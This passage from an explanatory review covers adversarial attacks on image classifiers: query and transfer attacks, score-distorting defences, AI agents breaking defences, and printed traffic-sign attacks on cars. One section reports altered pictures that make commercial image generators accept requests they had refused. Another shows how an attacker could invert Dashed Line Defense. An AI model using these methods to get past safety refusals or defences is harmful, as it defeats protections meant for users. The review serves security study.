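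Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simple model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises from very low to the full 3,072, the average squared distance from a random picture falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, four times as far as the usual CIFAR-10 budget lets an attacker move. The model explains why high-dimensional sets are closer, but not why adversarial examples are as close as they are. A stronger test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional manifolds and see whether they resist attacks.

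### Where robust networks and people still part

Robust networks and people also give different labels to some pictures that lie outside the budget around any photograph. Reznik and colleagues found such pictures by adjusting the input of an image generator until two robust networks confidently gave different labels. Their search used only the networks' outputs, so hidden gradients could not have affected it.

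Each of the four networks matched people only about half the time, a result that pairing networks that disagree does not guarantee. In simulations where one network labelled the pictures as people do, that network matched people 85.5–87.9% of the time. The real networks stayed near half even on pictures where all ten viewers chose the same label.

This is consistent with the networks' robust accuracy, because adversarial training constrains the label only within a small distance of the training photographs. It does not specify where the boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever" should run elsewhere. The study used only eight categories and images that often looked odd, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary photographs.

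## What a real attacker must know and spend

Most of the attacks so far assumed a white-box attacker, who has the network's parameters and knows the defence, with as much computing time as necessary. Someone who runs a vision system could fairly reply that real attackers seldom have all this. Companies often keep their networks on their own servers, return only the answers, and can block a user who sends too many pictures. A defence that fails against a white-box attacker might still be good enough in practice.

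### Attackers who need no small change

Real attackers may know less than the research assumes, but they often have more freedom. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by the inputs they can use:

- indistinguishable change: the attacker receives a picture and may alter it only in ways that nobody can notice
- content-preserving change: the alteration may be obvious, as long as the picture still shows the same thing
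- non-suspicious input: anything that looks real to a person
- content-constrained input: anything that carries a certain content, such as an advertisement
- unconstrained input: anything at all

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes people couldn't notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter and keep the match watchable, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping. A spammer can build an advertising image from scratch, and a thief can show anything to the face recognition on a stolen phone.

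Researchers often justify defences with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A car has to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway, because stop signs blow over in the wind and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs on them. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a designer should accept more errors on ordinary signs in exchange for resistance to tiny changes.

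An attacker who can choose the input freely can also look for one that the system already gets wrong, a strategy that *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls "guess-and-check". If a classifier mislabels 1% of ordinary pictures, the attacker needs 100 tries on average and succeeds within 300 tries 95% of the time. For this attacker, the natural error rate measures how much work an attack takes, so lowering it improves security. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that errors found by attackers are still errors and worth removing.

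An attacker who can submit any image can submit one altered by projected gradient descent (PGD) instead of trying natural images until the system misclassifies one. Cutting natural errors tenfold makes that guessing take ten times as many attempts on average, but it doesn't prevent the PGD attack. The extra attempts matter if a person has to stage each one, and much less if a program can send thousands.

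It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves last. If the attacker's method does not depend on the defender's network, it produces pictures from a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect some and train on them. Spam filtering is a repeated contest of this kind. Carlini and Wagner showed that ten detectors fail against an attacker who moves last, but Gilmer and colleagues note that this leaves open whether the detectors could help a defender who keeps responding to new attacks.

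### Attacking through queries

An attacker without the parameters can estimate the gradient from the system's answers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for systems that return scores. The attacker submits many copies of a picture, each moved slightly in a random direction, and measures how much each move changes the top label's lead over the runner-up. Averaging the directions, weighted by these changes, gives an estimate of the gradient, much as in the attack on k-Winners-Take-All. The attacker then moves the picture a short way against this estimate to shrink the lead, and repeats the process.

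The average works because the parts of the random directions perpendicular to the gradient tend to cancel, but this takes many queries. If the lead changes almost linearly around a picture with n values, the match between an estimate from m directions and the true gradient is about √(m/(m + n)), where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. With 100 queries, the match is 0.18 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.03 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values.

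Random search can need fewer queries. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, changes square patches of the picture and keeps a change if it reduces the correct label's lead over the next most likely label. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, ran it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that an undefended network had labelled correctly. With 2,500 queries per picture and changes of up to about 13 levels per value, accuracy fell to 3.1%. If the system returns only a label, attackers have to search along the decision boundary, which often takes more queries.

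Turnbull and Čevora's advice to limit queries makes sense against these attacks. If a service allowed each user 100 queries a day, an attacker would need 25 days to make 2,500 queries, unless they opened more accounts. The limit does nothing against a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the picture on a different network and sends only the result.

### Transfer attacks on deployed systems

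In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested transfer attacks on commercial vision-language models. They used CLIP models, which have public parameters and turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. For each photograph, they chose different target content and ran ordinary PGD on several CLIP models at once to bring the photograph's numbers close to those of the target. The perturbation budget was usually 8/255. They could build the altered picture without querying the system under attack or knowing its design.

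The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.2, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, along with related image generators.

| Effect of the altered picture | Systems tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| System calls a photograph of a real historical event fake | 6 | 37.5–100% |
| System names a chosen wrong public figure | 4 | 22–54% |
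| System fails to name the right public figure | 4 | 84–96% |
| Image generator accepts a request it had refused for the original | 3 | 70–100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate in the test with historical photographs and a Gemini 3 model had the highest, but that test used only eight photographs. In the tests with public figures, the better measure is how often a model gave the wrong name the attacker had chosen, because the other rate also counts ordinary failures to recognise someone. Those tests left out the GPT and Claude models because they decline to identify people.

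Zhang and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds, since an attacker can try several versions on a private account and publish only one that works. If each version independently had a 22% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is 92%. Real outcomes are probably not independent, but a few trial queries would stay within almost any query limit.

Images with prominent text were harder to attack, and attacks on images of medicine packaging needed a perturbation budget of 32/255. Even small changes left traces that an attentive viewer could see at high resolution. Systems that explained their answers at length sometimes mentioned the content the attacker had chosen, which could alert the user.

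Zhang and colleagues argue that small changes matter here because people trust the system's judgement of a picture they can see for themselves. This partly answers Gilmer and colleagues, who found no use for such changes. But the altered picture only has to look unsuspicious, not indistinguishable from the original, because the user never sees the original.

Keeping a defence secret also gives some protection. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that read web-shop pages containing attacked pictures. When the attacker did not know the defence, the agents' accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker knew the defence, and used BPDA against the compression and averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise. The difference is about 30 points, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error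 of roughly ten points. But compression and noise are among the first defences an attacker would guess.

### Scores that mislead on purpose

A service that has to return scores can try to make them useless to an attacker. If it adds random noise, the attacker can repeat queries and average the noise away, as Javeri and colleagues note. Some newer defences therefore distort the scores in a fixed way and leave the label unchanged.

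An earlier defence of this kind, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, divides the possible leads into intervals. Its simplest version reports a rising lead within an interval when the true lead falls, so an attacker who looks for falling leads goes the wrong way. The attacker's obvious response is to look for rising leads instead. A second version mixes rising and falling stretches, but Fu and colleagues weakened it with an attack that reverses direction whenever it gets stuck.

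Their own Dashed Line Defense adds deliberate jumps. Write the true lead as kτ + r, where τ is the length of an interval, k is a whole number and r is the remainder. Depending on which of many narrow bands r falls into, the defence reports one of two values:

kτ + hτ + (1 − h)r or kτ + hτ − hr.

Fu and colleagues used τ = 6 and h = 0.3, so true leads below 6 become 1.8 + 0.7r or 1.8 − 0.3r.

| True lead | Reported lead |
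|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.30 |
| 4.4 | 4.88 |
| 4.3 | 0.51 |
| 4.1 | 4.67 |
| 4.0 | 0.60 |

Suppose an attacker has reached a true lead of 4.4 but sees 4.88. A change that lowers the true lead to 4.3 looks like a huge success. From there, lowering it further to 4.1 or 4.0 looks like a setback, and the attacker would see an improvement if it rose to 5.0.

Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Square Attack, three of them adapted to such traps. The table gives accuracy for RegNet-Y, one of their three ImageNet networks.

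| Attacker's rule | No defence | Earlier defence, simple | Earlier defence, mixed | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep changes that lower the lead | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Sometimes keep a worse change | 32.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Keep worse changes less and less often | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

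On these figures, the new defence has the highest worst-case accuracy, 66.3%. But that figure comes from a weak attack rule, which left even the undefended network with 61.5% accuracy. The test therefore shows that these four rules fail, but it is little guide to what a better rule could do.

The formulas also suggest a better attack that none of the four rules uses. For true leads below 6, every reported lead above 1.8 comes from the rising formula and every one below 1.8 from the falling formula. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore recover the true lead. For example, a report of 4.88 means a true lead of (4.88 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.4, and 0.51 means (1.8 − 0.51)/0.3 = 4.3. The same calculation works in every other interval. Using the recovered leads, the ordinary attack should do as well as it did against the undefended network. Keeping the two constants secret would not help for long,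 because as a picture changes gradually, the reported lead jumps between two lines whose slopes have the ratio 0.7 to −0.3, and an attacker can work out h from that ratio.

Dashed Line Defense doesn't move the decision boundary, so every adversarial example still works once someone finds it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence has no effect on attacks that use only labels. It also can't stop an adversarial image built on another network.

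### What expertise costs

Human experts broke all thirteen defences in the 2020 study, but few attackers have their skill. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how far AI agents can replace that skill. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures, within a standard limit on the size of the change, so that the defence misclassifies them. The benchmark has 24 defences rewritten as clean exercises for a course and 51 in the original research code or another researcher's version of it. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures falls below half its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

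The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real-world defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, breaking 75% and 79%, but Sonnet 3.5 broke only 13% of the real-world defences while Opus 4 broke 30%.

The low scores on real code do not mean that the unbroken defences are secure. The March 2025 version of Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) records how far each agent got. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and broke 11 with a multi-step attack. More of its failures came from not getting the code to run than from any later step. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that the version lacks.

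A perfect score may also be impossible. The leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps about four fifths of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so an equally robust defence would count as unbroken under the best known attacks.

Carlini and colleagues report that the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, far less than an expert's time. The agents analyse each defence separately and succeed in a substantial minority of cases, although Tramèr and colleagues had thought that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

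All these models are long superseded. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists none newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the published scores probably understate what current agents can do. Results from neighbouring fields also suggest that current agents are more capable. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. In *ExploitGym*, a test on 898 real software flaws, Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. The need for expertise is therefore becoming a weaker barrier to attackers, although neither result concerns vision defences.

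### Printed signs and commercial cars

Attacking a physical object is harder than attacking a digital image because a printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light, on a camera system that the attacker can't inspect. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They took three published methods that use printed stickers to hide a traffic sign from a network, designed the stickers using two public networks, and drove four recent car models from bestselling brands past the signs.

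All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of 30 combinations of method, public network, car and sign, 28 never hid the sign. The other two, both tested on stop signs with the same car, hid the sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested transfer between research networks.

This is good evidence that published attack rates can greatly overstate the danger to a working product. Its main limits are that the cars drove at only 5 miles per hour, in sunshine, with three runs per combination. An earlier study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions.

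Wang and colleagues offer an explanation from the design of the whole system. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second and kept it in memory until they had passed its position, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed in every stretch of road where the car could recognise it. To create a false sign, it only has to succeed once. If an attack works with probability p in each of m stretches, independently, the chances are

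hiding: p^m; false sign: 1 − (1 − p)^m.

Memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to create a false one. For p = ½ and five stretches, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and creates a false one 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to white-box attacks they had measured outdoors on research networks. One hiding method succeeded in 57% of video frames on average, but in only 6.6% of simulated drives. For another method, the estimates were 45% for hiding a sign and 88% for creating one, although the false sign had fooled the network in far fewer single frames.

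However, memory does not explain the road test results well. The stickers fooled only one car, which had memory, and they all failed on the only car without it. Differences between the cars' networks and the public ones could matter more, but nobody outside the companies can examine the cars' networks.

The stickers were also static attacks, which Wang and colleagues built without using the cars' responses. An adaptive attacker could rent the vulnerable car model, try the same six stop-sign stickers in an empty car park, and keep the two that worked.
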